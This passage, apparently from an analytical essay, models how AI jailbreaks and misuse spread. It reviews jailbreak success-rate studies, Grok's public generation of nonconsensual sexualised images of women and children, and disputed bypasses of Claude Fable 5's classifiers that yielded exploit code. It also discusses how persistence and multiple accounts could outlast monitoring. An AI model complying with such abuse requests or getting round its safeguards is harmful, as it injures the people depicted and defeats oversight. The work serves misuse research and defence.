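The duplicates may still have influenced the success rates. Running 198 techniques in 71 versions on nine models takes 126,522 tests, but *PrompTrend* reports 199,368 and attributes the excess to retries after technical failures. That figure is exactly 312 × 71 × 9, which suggests that the tests covered all 312 items. If so, widely copied jailbreaks count several times in the averages.

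### Did popular jailbreaks work better?

Gasmi and colleagues also gave each jailbreak a risk score from 0 to 100, based partly on its popularity. They designed the score with six components but tested a simpler version, the average of three: harm potential (H), technical sophistication (S) and community adoption (A), which measures engagement with the posts:

score = (H + S + A) / 3

Jailbreaks with higher scores succeeded more often. The correlation was 0.318, so the score accounted for about 10% of the variation in success. But the researchers did not test community adoption separately, so harm and sophistication could account for the whole correlation. A jailbreak with 60 for harm, 60 for sophistication and 0 for community adoption gets the same overall score, 40, as one with 10, 10 and 100.

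The timing is also a problem because people may engage more with jailbreaks that already work, as *Do Anything Now* suggested about the large families of 2023. To test whether early popularity predicts later success, researchers would have to record engagement before testing the jailbreaks. *PrompTrend* includes a plan to retest jailbreaks after 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, but the study did not carry it out.

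The validation is also weak, because the researchers chose the risk bands after seeing the results and checked them on the same data. At first, the top risk band began at 40, but jailbreaks scoring 42 to 47 worked less often than those scoring 34 to 41. The researchers then redrew the bands to put both groups in the same one, from 34 to 66. With the new bands, the success rate was 11.3% for low-risk jailbreaks and 16.9% for moderate-risk ones. No jailbreak reached the high-risk band.

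Those two rates are also far above the overall rate of 2.0%, and *PrompTrend* does not explain the difference. The validation used 22,152 cases, exactly a ninth of all the tests, so each case may combine the results for nine models. If a case counted as a success when any one of the nine produced harmful output, a 2% rate per model could produce a rate of roughly 14% per case, which is the average across the two bands.

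In a contest described in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), the most common type of jailbreak was again not the one that succeeded most often. That type, impersonation and fiction, accounted for 51% of the dialogues.

### Success per try and per person

A success rate depends heavily on how the answers are judged. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight published jailbreak methods on three open-weight models in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. One method succeeded 96.0% of the time when every answer without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, but only 2.7% of the time when a language model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing. Many of the answers counted as successes under the first test had not answered the request at all. A company that changed how it judges answers could therefore report a large change in misuse when nothing else had changed.

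The number of tries matters as well. If each try has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each try had an independent 2% chance of success, the average in *PrompTrend*, someone who tried 34 times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Nguyen and colleagues point out that real tries are not independent, because some requests are harder than others. Still, the success rate per person can be much higher than the rate per try.

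Forecasting misuse requires the success rate per person. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, a thousand attempts produce about 20 people who succeed when a thousand people try once each, but about nine when ten people try a hundred times each.

### Jailbreak posts on r/ChatGPT

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) provides the longest series on public interest in jailbreaks. It covers 137,154 posts on the Reddit forum from December 2022 to November 2025, using software to find recurring topics and a language model to label the posts. Posts about jailbreak prompts or techniques peaked at 3.8% of the total in March 2023 and had fallen to 0.4% by November 2025. At the forum's average of 125 posts a day, that is a drop from about five a day to one every two days. Posts about jailbreaks that use a persona, such as DAN, fell from 2.0% to 0.3%, but this decline was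 not statistically significant.

Interest in the restrictions lasted longer. Posts about censorship or content policy made up 5.9% of the total in January 2023 and 5.4% in November 2025, so it seems unlikely that people stopped posting jailbreaks simply because they had come to accept refusals.

Users may have moved to specialist forums or found that fewer jailbreaks worked. The study excludes deleted and removed posts, so heavier moderation could also have contributed to the decline. Dai and colleagues stress that posts reflect what people think is worth posting, and a jailbreak was more of a novelty in early 2023. Someone who uses one every day has little reason to announce it. The decline is good evidence that jailbreaks became a smaller part of this forum's public discussion, but weak evidence that attempts became rarer.

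The series can't easily show whether each new model sets off a new round of jailbreaking. Dai and colleagues looked for changes around major releases, but they described each topic with straight-line trends, which they acknowledge are poorly suited to brief surges. The daily labels behind those trends would be more useful for fitting a contagion model.

### What AI companies count

Anthropic screens all traffic to models protected by its newer safeguards with a detector that takes little computing power. This detector passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one, which examines both the user's messages and the model's answers. OpenAI forbids attempts to circumvent its safeguards and uses automated systems to look for possible violations. Neither company appears to publish a regular count of jailbreak attempts. Such a count could rise because detection improved, even if people made no more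 attempts.

The companies' threat reports give other figures, such as risk ratings of banned accounts. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Guru, Moix and Klein analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

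That increase doesn't show that jailbreaks succeeded more often. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and their risk score combines the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. They counted accounts and hacking techniques, but did not separate users who got past a refusal from users who were never refused. They also did not report how many people tried something similar and failed, which is needed to calculate a success rate.

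Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes them as notable and novel cases rather than typical misuse, so their number doesn't measure how common misuse was. Only one involved the company's Fable or Mythos models, and it was a case of distillation, the use of a model's outputs to train another. Strong safeguards, fewer attempts or misuse that investigators missed could each explain this. A count of attempts on each model would help distinguish these explanations.

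There may be a way to publish such counts without exposing private conversations. Anthropic has given outside research partners access to a system that sorts samples of conversations into categories and returns only descriptions and totals. If researchers could use it to count attempts and successes each week, they would have much better data than toxicity scores provide. However, the system drops any category with too few conversations or accounts, so a new jailbreak could be missing from the totals in its first days, when a forecaster would most need to see it.

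## The wave of Grok image abuse, December 2025 to January 2026

Around New Year 2026, users of X had its built-in chatbot, Grok, alter a huge number of photographs. Many asked for women to be shown undressed or in sexual poses, and some of the pictures showed children. Grok posted the results publicly, so outsiders could count the misuse itself, whereas with most jailbreaks they can count only posts about the method.

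Most of these requests were not jailbreaks in the strict sense. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European nonprofit, notes that users did not need to work around any restrictions, because Grok complied with simple, direct requests. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) later found that the companies behind Grok had launched the tool without proper safeguards. Users spread the knowledge that Grok would comply with such requests. Anyone could copy the requests without skill, so they probably spread more easily than a jailbreak that takes effort and often fails.

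Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that people once had to find a tool, obtain a photo, make the image in private and then distribute it. On X, a single public reply did all of this and showed the method to everyone reading the thread. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok in the last week of December. About 95% were replies, nearly all of them under somebody else's post.

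### From a new feature to a paywall

The practice began before the wave. The Quint searched X and found a successful request from 17 December, more on 27 December and hundreds by 30 December. On 24 December, Elon Musk, who controls both X and Grok's developer, xAI, announced a feature for editing images with Grok. The feature worked on other people's photos without their permission. The timeline in Harrison Dupré (2026), *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images*, places the take-off between 28 and 31 December.

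On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Interest exploded that day, according to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). The company Peryton Intelligence dates the peak in requests to 2 January. On 8 or 9 January (sources differ), X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok a few days later. On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped the account from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing.

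Grok's separate app and website continued to produce such images. Regulators took longer to act, and an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect only in December 2026, as Vergnolle (2026) notes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

### What the counts measured

The published figures range from about a hundred requests to three million images. They mostly measure different things.

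The New York Times got its total, more than 4.4 million images in nine days, from a company that collects posts on X. To estimate how many were sexualised images of women, it ran 525,000 of them through two AI models and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, CCDH classed 12,995 of them as sexualised and applied that proportion to the 4.6 million images Grok had made.

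| Source | Figure | What it covers | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peryton Intelligence | 199,612 | Requests on the peak day | 2 January |
| Conger and colleagues | 1.8 million (41%) | Sexualised images of women | 31 December to 8 January |
| CCDH | 3.0 million (65%) | Sexualised images of anyone | 29 December to 8 January |
| Bouchaud | 53% of 20,000 | Images with people in minimal attire | 25 December to 1 January |

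Sampling error in the CCDH figure is under one percentage point, so it cannot explain the gap between 41% and 65%. The New York Times estimate was deliberately conservative and covered only women, while the CCDH included men and children and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. The CCDH estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise because it rests on 101 images in the sample. Given sampling error alone, the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000.

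None of these figures is an exact count of misuse events, because some people asked for pictures of themselves or invited others to make them. SpaceDaily reported that the CCDH did not say how many of the images were made without consent. The nonconsensual share was probably large, since most people who called on Grok did so under someone else's post.

Other figures cover shorter periods. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour on 5 and 6 January, or 160,000 a day. Indicator gives 6,700 as the total for the whole 24 hours, which is probably a mistake. Oh also found that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised, according to Fortune (2026). Her two figures imply about 190,000 images a day in total, well under half the New York Times average of 490,000, so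 she probably saw only part of the output.

DW reported that Reuters counted 102 attempts in ten minutes on 2 January to get Grok to put people in bikinis. At that rate, there would be about 15,000 attempts a day, a fourteenth of Peryton's figure for the same date.

Joining such points into a curve would be a serious mistake. On 31 December, the detection company Copyleaks saw roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it was watching, or about 1,440 a day. Plotting that figure before Oh's 160,000 would suggest that the abuse had doubled every 18 hours for five days, but much of the apparent growth came from a change in who was counting.

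### The Bass model

Musk's post and the news coverage are examples of an external push, in which a broadcast leads people to adopt something without contact with another adopter. Frank Bass, a marketing researcher, published a model with a term for this in 1969, to describe sales of new household products. If N people will eventually adopt and A have done so already, then:

dA/dt = (p + qA/N)(N − A)

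The last bracket is the number of people who have not yet adopted. Each of them adopts at rate p because of the external push and at rate qA/N because of imitation, which strengthens as more people adopt.

If p is zero, adoption spreads only by imitation. The number of new adopters per day then follows a symmetrical bell curve. If q is zero, the busiest day is the first, because the push never gets stronger and the number of people left to persuade keeps falling. With both at work, and q larger than p, new adoptions follow a bell curve that begins partway up its rising side. They peak after this many days:

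ln(q/p) / (p + q)

The date of the peak is a poor measure of imitation. If p is 0.1 a day, the adoption rate peaks after about two days whether q is 0.17 or 1.1. But it rises by only about 7% before the peak in the first case and more than triples in the second.

The basic model keeps p constant, though the effect of a single post fades within days. The trend had other publicity too. The gaming site esports.gg reported in *How “Hey Grok” turned X’s AI into a sexualized free-for-all* that one adult-content creator's posts about the trend drew 30 million impressions on 2 January. That is about 150 impressions from one creator for every request Peryton counted that day. Critical news coverage may also have taught people the method.

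### How fast the images increased

There seems to be no public table of Grok's daily output, but the totals give a rough estimate for 29 and 30 December. Grok posted 311,762 images from 22 to 30 December and more than 4.4 million over the next nine days. The CCDH's total of 4.6 million covers those nine days plus 29 and 30 December, so Grok posted about 200,000 images on those two days if the two totals are comparable. A caption in *Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*, a reprint of the New York Times article, gives the wave's peak.

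| Period | Images of all kinds per day |
|---|---|
| 22 to 28 December | About 16,000 |
| 29 and 30 December | About 100,000 |
| 31 December to 8 January | About 490,000 |
| Height of the wave | Nearly 600,000 |

Output was growing before Musk's post, but because the totals are rounded, the increase between the first two rows could be anywhere from about twofold to eightfold.

Daily output then stayed high. Nine days at 600,000 would have produced 5.4 million images, only a million more than the total. At most three of the nine days can therefore have had fewer than 300,000 images, which rules out a slow build-up to a peak in the second week of January. If Grok posted 100,000 images on 30 December, and its daily output grew at a constant rate to 600,000 and stayed there, output must have doubled at least once every day and a half while it was growing. If it started at 140,000, doubling every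 two days would have been enough.

### Push or imitation?

Whether imitation alone can explain these totals depends on how long people keep making images.

If everyone makes the same number of images, all on the day they first try the feature, daily images follow the Bass curve of new adopters. Imitation alone cannot fit the totals. A bell curve with 4.4 million images in nine days and no more than 600,000 on any day would include at least 380,000 on 29 and 30 December, nearly twice as many as the totals allow.

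A model with a push on 31 December can fit the wave. With p at 0.1, imitation (q) at 0.17 and a maximum of 600,000 images a day, output starts at about 560,000 a day, peaks on 2 January and totals about 4.45 million over nine days. The push accounts for nearly 60% of all eventual adoption. The other example, with stronger imitation (q at 1.1), peaks on the same date but produces only 1.8 million images in the whole wave.

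Suppose instead that everyone who starts keeps making images at a steady pace until X intervenes. The number of images per day is then proportional to the total number of people who have started, and imitation alone fits all the totals. The number of users would have to double about every 22 hours at first, and half of the eventual users would have joined by the early hours of 1 January. Musk's post would then have come during a rise that had already begun.

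These two explanations differ most on 31 December. The push would have produced about 575,000 images that day, and imitation alone about 220,000. An accurate figure for that day would be better evidence than the nine-day total. The New York Times description of a sudden explosion fits a push better, but a rise from 100,000 the day before to 220,000 would also have looked like an explosion.

A count of first-time users would be more useful still. Bouchaud's 20,000 images came from 8,500 users, an average of 2.4 each. Those users probably made more, since the sample left out most of Grok's images, but a sample of images over-represents the people who make the most. If the average user made 2.4 images during the nine days, 1.8 million people took part, compared with only 220,000 if the average was 20.

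### Would delayed adopters or sceptics help?

Adding a delay between hearing about the abuse and taking part, as in the SEIR model, makes the rapid rise harder to explain. In the imitation-only version, growth begins at 75% a day. If people lose interest after ten days on average, each active user would have to recruit 0.85 others a day early on with no delay, 1.5 with an average delay of one day, and 4 with an average delay of five days.

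A delay could also matter because some people may have seen such images in December but started making them only when Musk's post made it seem acceptable, or when enough others had joined in. The post would then have prompted many of them to start at once. To describe this with the SEIR model, a modeller would have to increase the rate at which people leave the delayed class from 31 December, which amounts to adding an external push.

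The SEIZ model, which includes a group for sceptics, could probably fit the data closely. But it has ten unknown numbers and there are only four rough figures to fit, so a close fit would be very weak evidence for the model. Its assumption that sceptics can draw attention to an idea is plausible here, because people who condemned the images often had to explain what Grok was doing, and some of their readers may have tried it. But no count separates these users from those who learned of it elsewhere.

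Nor can the totals show how many people saw the images and asked for none.

### Looking for copying in the requests

The wording of requests offers some evidence of imitation. For *Grok'd*, the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a nonprofit that investigates online abuse, collected about 1,640 requests from one hour on 7 January. More than half contained similar or repeated wording, and dozens were nearly identical.

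People surely copied some of these requests, but the similarity between them is weaker evidence of copying than it looks. CIR found the requests by searching for keywords, which guarantees some similarity. Short requests are also much more likely than long jailbreak prompts to match by coincidence.

The timing of requests could reveal more. In 1971, the statistician Alan Hawkes described a class of models, now called self-exciting or Hawkes models, in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. Seismologists use them for aftershocks. A simple version gives the expected rate of requests at time t as:

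λ(t) = μ(t) + Σ nωe^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ(t) is the rate of requests due to outside causes, and the sum runs over all earlier requests, made at times tᵢ. Each request directly prompts n others on average, and its influence fades at the rate ω. If n is below 1, each request due to an outside cause leads to 1/(1 − n) requests in total, including itself. A broadcast that directly prompts 1,000 requests would produce 2,000 in total if n is 0.5, and 10,000 if n is 0.9.

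After a single broadcast, requests should jump and then decline. Copying should instead produce clusters that grow out of earlier requests, perhaps in the same thread or among people who follow one another. A Hawkes model estimates how much of the activity comes from broadcasts and how much from copying. The Bass model attempts the same split with p and q, but the Hawkes model uses the time of every request, which provides far more information than a daily total.

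The modeller still has to decide how freely μ(t) can change. If it is constant, thousands of people who respond separately to the same Musk post will look as if they were copying one another, but if it can follow every rise and fall in requests, it will also include those that came from real copying. One compromise is to let μ(t) vary with the time of day and jump only at events chosen in advance, such as the new feature, Musk's post and the first major news stories. The modeller could then test the fitted model on later requests.

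Even this could confuse the effect of X's recommendation algorithm with imitation. The ranking on JailbreakChat poses the same problem. The confusion might not matter for a forecast, but it would matter to a company deciding whether to change the algorithm or suspend users.

### Why the images fell

The first sharp fall seems to have resulted from a product change. Conger and colleagues reported that the limit to paying users significantly reduced the number of images. AI Forensics found that verified users made 22% of Grok's images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users had continued at the same rate and everyone else had stopped, output would have dropped by 78% at once. The actual drop may have been smaller, since some people could have subscribed to continue.

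Interest faded much more slowly, if at all. Even if Grok was already making 600,000 images a day on 31 December, a steady decline of more than about 9% a day after 2 January would have brought the nine-day total below 4.4 million. At 9% a day, a 78% drop would take 16 days. But the totals cover all images, so sexualised ones could have declined faster.

The second change is harder to explain. AI Forensics found people in minimal attire in around half of Grok's images from 25 December to 1 January, but in fewer than 10% by 13 and 14 January. Limiting who can make images does not by itself change what they ask for. The brief suggests that X had added safeguards, which is plausible because X may have introduced its block on revealing clothing before announcing it on 14 January. Paying users may also have wanted different pictures, or been more cautious because X had their billing details.

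A modeller can represent the limit as a sudden drop in the number of people able to take part, and the block as a fall in the success rate, much like the update that stopped many jailbreaks in November 2023. Neither change shows that people had stopped wanting the images. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the standalone app still let people generate pictures without subscribing. Some users may have moved to the app, where the results were private and nobody outside the company could count them.

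### What continued in February and March

Fontana and colleagues provide the best evidence of what happened after the restrictions. X refused their request for research access, so they used ten accounts to check Grok's public replies at random times from 19 February to 27 March 2026. They collected about two million conversations, and Grok had made an image in 51,477 of them.

They could still retrieve the images in 50,041 of these conversations. An AI model flagged 2,643 as cases in which a user had explicitly asked for intimate imagery of a real person and Grok had complied. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of them, or 3.05% of the 50,041. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture, and excluding those lowers the share to 2.94%.

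The true share could easily be higher. To validate the AI model, three of the researchers labelled 100 conversations it had marked as abuse and 100 it had not. The model found 98.5% of the abusive requests in this sample, which is consistent with a single miss. But if it missed one case in every 100 unmarked conversations, it would have missed about 470 in the full data, and the share would rise to 4%. If all 1,436 conversations with missing images were also abusive, the share would be nearly 6% even without those 470.

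The 3% is not directly comparable with the earlier 53% or 65%, because those figures included any image of someone in minimal attire or a sexual pose, whether or not the user had explicitly asked for it. Fontana and colleagues had no data from before the restrictions and do not claim to measure the restrictions' effect.

Their daily series does show that the abuse persisted. The share was in the low single digits on most days, above 4% on several and slightly above 6% on one. The basic SIR and SEIR models can't produce a steady level like this unless a modeller adds newcomers or users who return after stopping.

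Of the 19,998 people who asked Grok for an image, 839 (4.2%) had at least one confirmed case. Of those 839 users, 80% had only one case, but the 170 repeat users accounted for 56% of all cases, and the nine most active for 20%, an average of 34 each. *Do Anything Now* found that almost the same share of accounts posted a single jailbreak. Both shares are probably too high, since an incomplete record makes some repeat users look like one-time users.

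This concentration makes it hard to convert between counts of misuse events and counts of people. If the nine most active users had stopped, a fifth of the recorded abuse would have disappeared, but the number of people involved would have fallen by only about 1%. Fontana and colleagues suggest that restricting repeat users could reduce the problem without eliminating it. But the SIR model treats all infectious people as equally contagious, so removing nine of the 839 would make almost no difference in it.

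## The jailbreak claims against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In the Grok case, outsiders could count the misuse but could only guess how many people had seen it. By contrast, the jailbreak claims against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 drew wide attention and a government order, but there is little public evidence that anyone used a jailbreak of the model to do harm.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a small group of organisations. Fable 5's most important extra protection is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests and answers. When they flag a request, the less capable Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards were triggered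 in fewer than 5% of sessions.

### Two separate claims

Within two days of the release, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have bypassed the safeguards. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny said the method involved several AI agents. Pliny posted screenshots of answers on subjects such as hacking and explosives, along with what was supposedly the model's system prompt (its standing instructions). Anthropic replied that some of the answers did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. It added that talking the model out of a refusal does not switch off the classifiers.

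The second claim was made in a private report by researchers at Amazon, who found a bypass that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives their report as the reason for the government's order. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, also attributed the order to a private report from a partner that both Anthropic and the government trusted.

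Many people treated the two claims as one. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) attributed the order to Pliny's post. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reported that both claims had alarmed officials. Later in June, *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier, 2026), by the security writer Bruce Schneier, repeated as fact that someone had bypassed the restrictions. A count of posts about "the Fable jailbreak" would therefore combine a public claim that Anthropic disputed with a private finding that hardly anyone had read.

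### Eighteen days without the model

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Willison (2026), in a post with the same title, reports that he ran a script that sent the model a greeting every minute or so, and that it stopped getting answers at 9:59 pm.

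| Date | Event | Could the public use Fable 5? |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases the model | Yes |
| By 11 June | Pliny claims a jailbreak on X | Yes |
| 12 June | The government issues its order | Until that evening |
| 26 June | The government lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again | No |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | No |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 with a new classifier | Yes |

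Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. Customers who used Fable 5 through other companies' cloud services got it back shortly after everyone else.

### How serious was the reported bypass?

Anthropic called the bypass narrow. It said less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration. In its view, a rule requiring recalls over findings like this would stop nearly all new releases by leading AI companies.

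Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) describes a post in which Sacks gave the administration's side. He said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that the government acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. He argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. The news outlet Semafor reported that the government also acted because it suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak.

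Sacks judged the seriousness of the bypass by the barrier it had crossed, while Anthropic judged it by what an attacker would gain beyond other available tools. A bypass can cross an important barrier and still give an attacker nothing new. But officials had reason to worry about what else the technique might unlock, because one modest demonstration doesn't establish its limits.

The best outside evidence comes from Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report after Anthropic gave her a copy. She writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused at first, then helped with what she considers ordinary defensive work, and the researchers needed several manual steps to turn its output into test scripts. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her, according to an extract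 that Willison (2026) published. Dozens of practitioners signed an open letter that took much the same view, but Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the report.

Her account supports Anthropic's, but Anthropic's first statement mentioned only the discovery of minor vulnerabilities, and the company disclosed the exploit code on 30 June. Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 treat exploit development as high-risk work that the classifiers should block. The bypass therefore arguably went beyond what those rules allow, even if other models would have written the same code.

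Moussouris also argued that nobody could fix the behaviour without making the model worse at defence, and her warning was largely right. Anthropic says its fix, a classifier, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it acknowledged that the classifier also flags more harmless coding requests. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes users complaining about this within days.

Sacks's charge that the company refused to act is harder to settle. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, which supports part of the charge, but it is unclear whether he also refused to fix the bypass. Anthropic says that government testers examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick posted that the government had worked with Anthropic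 "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The approval does not show whether officials had come to see the original bypass as minor.

### What a contagion model could have used

In June, a modeller could have counted views and reposts of Pliny's post, counted news stories, and collected copies of any technique that appeared online.

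Views and reposts might well have followed a smooth curve, with another rise when the government's order acted as an external push. But the public could not use Fable 5 from 13 to 30 June, so people who first heard of a jailbreak in those 18 days could not have tried it on the model then. A forecast that assumed a fixed number of misuse events per thousand views would have wrongly predicted misuse during that period.

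Copies of a technique would be better evidence, but they are easy to miscount. Screenshots show what a model supposedly answered, which may not be enough for anyone to repeat the result. People can copy the alleged system prompt exactly, so a search for near-identical texts, like the one Shen and colleagues ran on prompts from 2023, could wrongly count the copies as a prompt family. Yet Anthropic publishes its system prompts and does not regard their disclosure as a security risk. The same search could also miss a real method if several AI agents write new prompts each time, because two people could use that method without sending similar text.

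There was no public post of the Amazon bypass to copy. Press accounts revealed its general idea, but they appeared while the model was offline, and Anthropic had added the new classifier by the time it came back online.

### Hearing of a method and having it

The earlier calculation of expected misuse assumed that everyone counted had seen the jailbreak itself. If the count covers people who have seen only a *claim*, the calculation needs another factor, m, the share of them who obtain a usable method:

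expected misuse events = V × m × t × s × h

Here V is the number of people who see the claim, t is the share of them who try the method, s is the share of those who succeed, and h is the share of those who then do harm. In the earlier example, 100,000 people saw a jailbreak and the expected number of misuse events was two. If the same number see only a claim, and one in 1,000 of them obtains the method, the expected number is 0.002.

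News coverage can raise V while lowering m. Suppose 100 people have the method, and coverage increases the audience for the claim from 100,000 to ten million. The share with the method falls from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, and expected misuse stays the same. A modeller who treated m as constant would predict a hundredfold increase in misuse.

Attention to a jailbreak claim can still affect misuse even if the method doesn't spread. It may prompt people to look for their own jailbreaks, and Hall expected tens of thousands of researchers to test Fable 5 once it returned. It also alerts the company, so a claim that spreads quickly may lead to an early fix. The most widely discussed jailbreaks could therefore cause less harm than obscure ones.

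Some jailbreak methods that worked on Fable 5 were available before either claim. Hall's company, 0DIN, pays researchers for jailbreaks and tests new models against its collection. It found that 11 jailbreaks it already knew about worked on Fable 5 on the first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Testing stopped when Anthropic suspended the model, so the true number could be higher. Hall doesn't give the size of the collection or the standard for success, and 0DIN sells a scanner for this kind of testing.

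Anthropic's launch post reports a more favourable result. Fable 5 complied with none of an outside partner's harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, even when the partner added any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. The two findings are compatible if 0DIN's successes involved other subjects, longer conversations or a lower standard. They also show why the number of known jailbreaks is a poor guide to how many are dangerous.

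### A jailbreak that its author withheld

In July 2026, another claim drew attention without giving readers anything to use. Its author announced a universal jailbreak but withheld the method.

The announcement could travel from person to person as a rumour does, with ignorants, spreaders and stiflers, and a rumour model might fit the curve of its spread well. But readers would have learned only that a jailbreak existed, so they could not have passed on the method or checked that it worked. The news might have encouraged some of them to search for a similar jailbreak, and a method withheld from the public may still circulate in private.

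A draft severity scale that Anthropic published after Fable 5's return makes a similar distinction. It scores jailbreaks on four qualities:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- Breadth is the number of different tasks or targets it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the method into a working attack.
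- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the method.

A jailbreak gets the full score for discoverability if its method is public and zero if a trusted reporter keeps the method confidential. The number of people who have heard of the jailbreak doesn't affect the score.

Anthropic adds the four scores together, so a secret jailbreak can still rate as severe. This makes sense for a company deciding how urgently to act, because a secret can leak. Forecasting misuse requires multiplying the scores instead, because nobody else can misuse a method that only its author has, however powerful it is.

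If capability gain is zero, the other scores are not added and the jailbreak gets the lowest rating. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability from 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it then would have been severe, but one that did so today would rate zero because every scanner detects it. A jailbreak can therefore become less harmful even as more people use it. The Amazon bypass would probably rate zero too, if Anthropic's account of it is right. But Anthropic drew up the scale after the dispute, and the scale reflects the company's side of the argument.

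### How fixes and monitoring weaken the link

A targeted fix reduces the success rate, s, but people who know the method still know it. If the new classifier lets through 1% of attempts, a thousand people who each try once will get about ten answers between them. Anthropic says the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker.

Persistence could undo some of this, since 69 independent tries at 1% each give an even chance of success. Monitoring makes that many tries harder to complete. Suppose that each failed attempt carries a 10% chance of losing the account. The chance of succeeding before that happens is:

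0.01 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.9) ≈ 0.09

So a person who would otherwise succeed eventually now has about a 9% chance. With ten accounts, the chance rises to about 62%, so monitoring also needs to link the same person's accounts. The 10% is invented, and the 99% block rate applies only to the reported technique. Reworded versions could get through more often, as they did after OpenAI's November 2023 update.

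Neither measure necessarily affects the number of posts over time. Monitoring removes people who try a jailbreak, but many people who repost a claim never try it. A contagion model fitted to posts could therefore still predict posts accurately while greatly overestimating misuse.

### What only Anthropic could see

Anthropic had the prompts, the answers, the classifiers' decisions and the accounts behind them, and it knew which model had produced each answer. Outsiders had difficulty identifying the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional testers could not readily tell whether Fable 5 or a weaker model had responded. Some of the jailbreak successes people posted may have been answers from Opus 4.8.

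Anthropic also required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days, so the conversations from the model's first three days online were still on file throughout the suspension. Once the company had seen the Amazon report, it could in principle have searched all of them for earlier uses of the same technique, which outsiders could not do.

SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic had reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. This is the most direct evidence about misuse, but the article appeared in the week of the release, so the review covered at most a few days. Anthropic also had an interest in finding no misuse. Only one case in its later report on disrupted operations involved Fable or Mythos, which is consistent with little misuse, but the report covered only selected cases.

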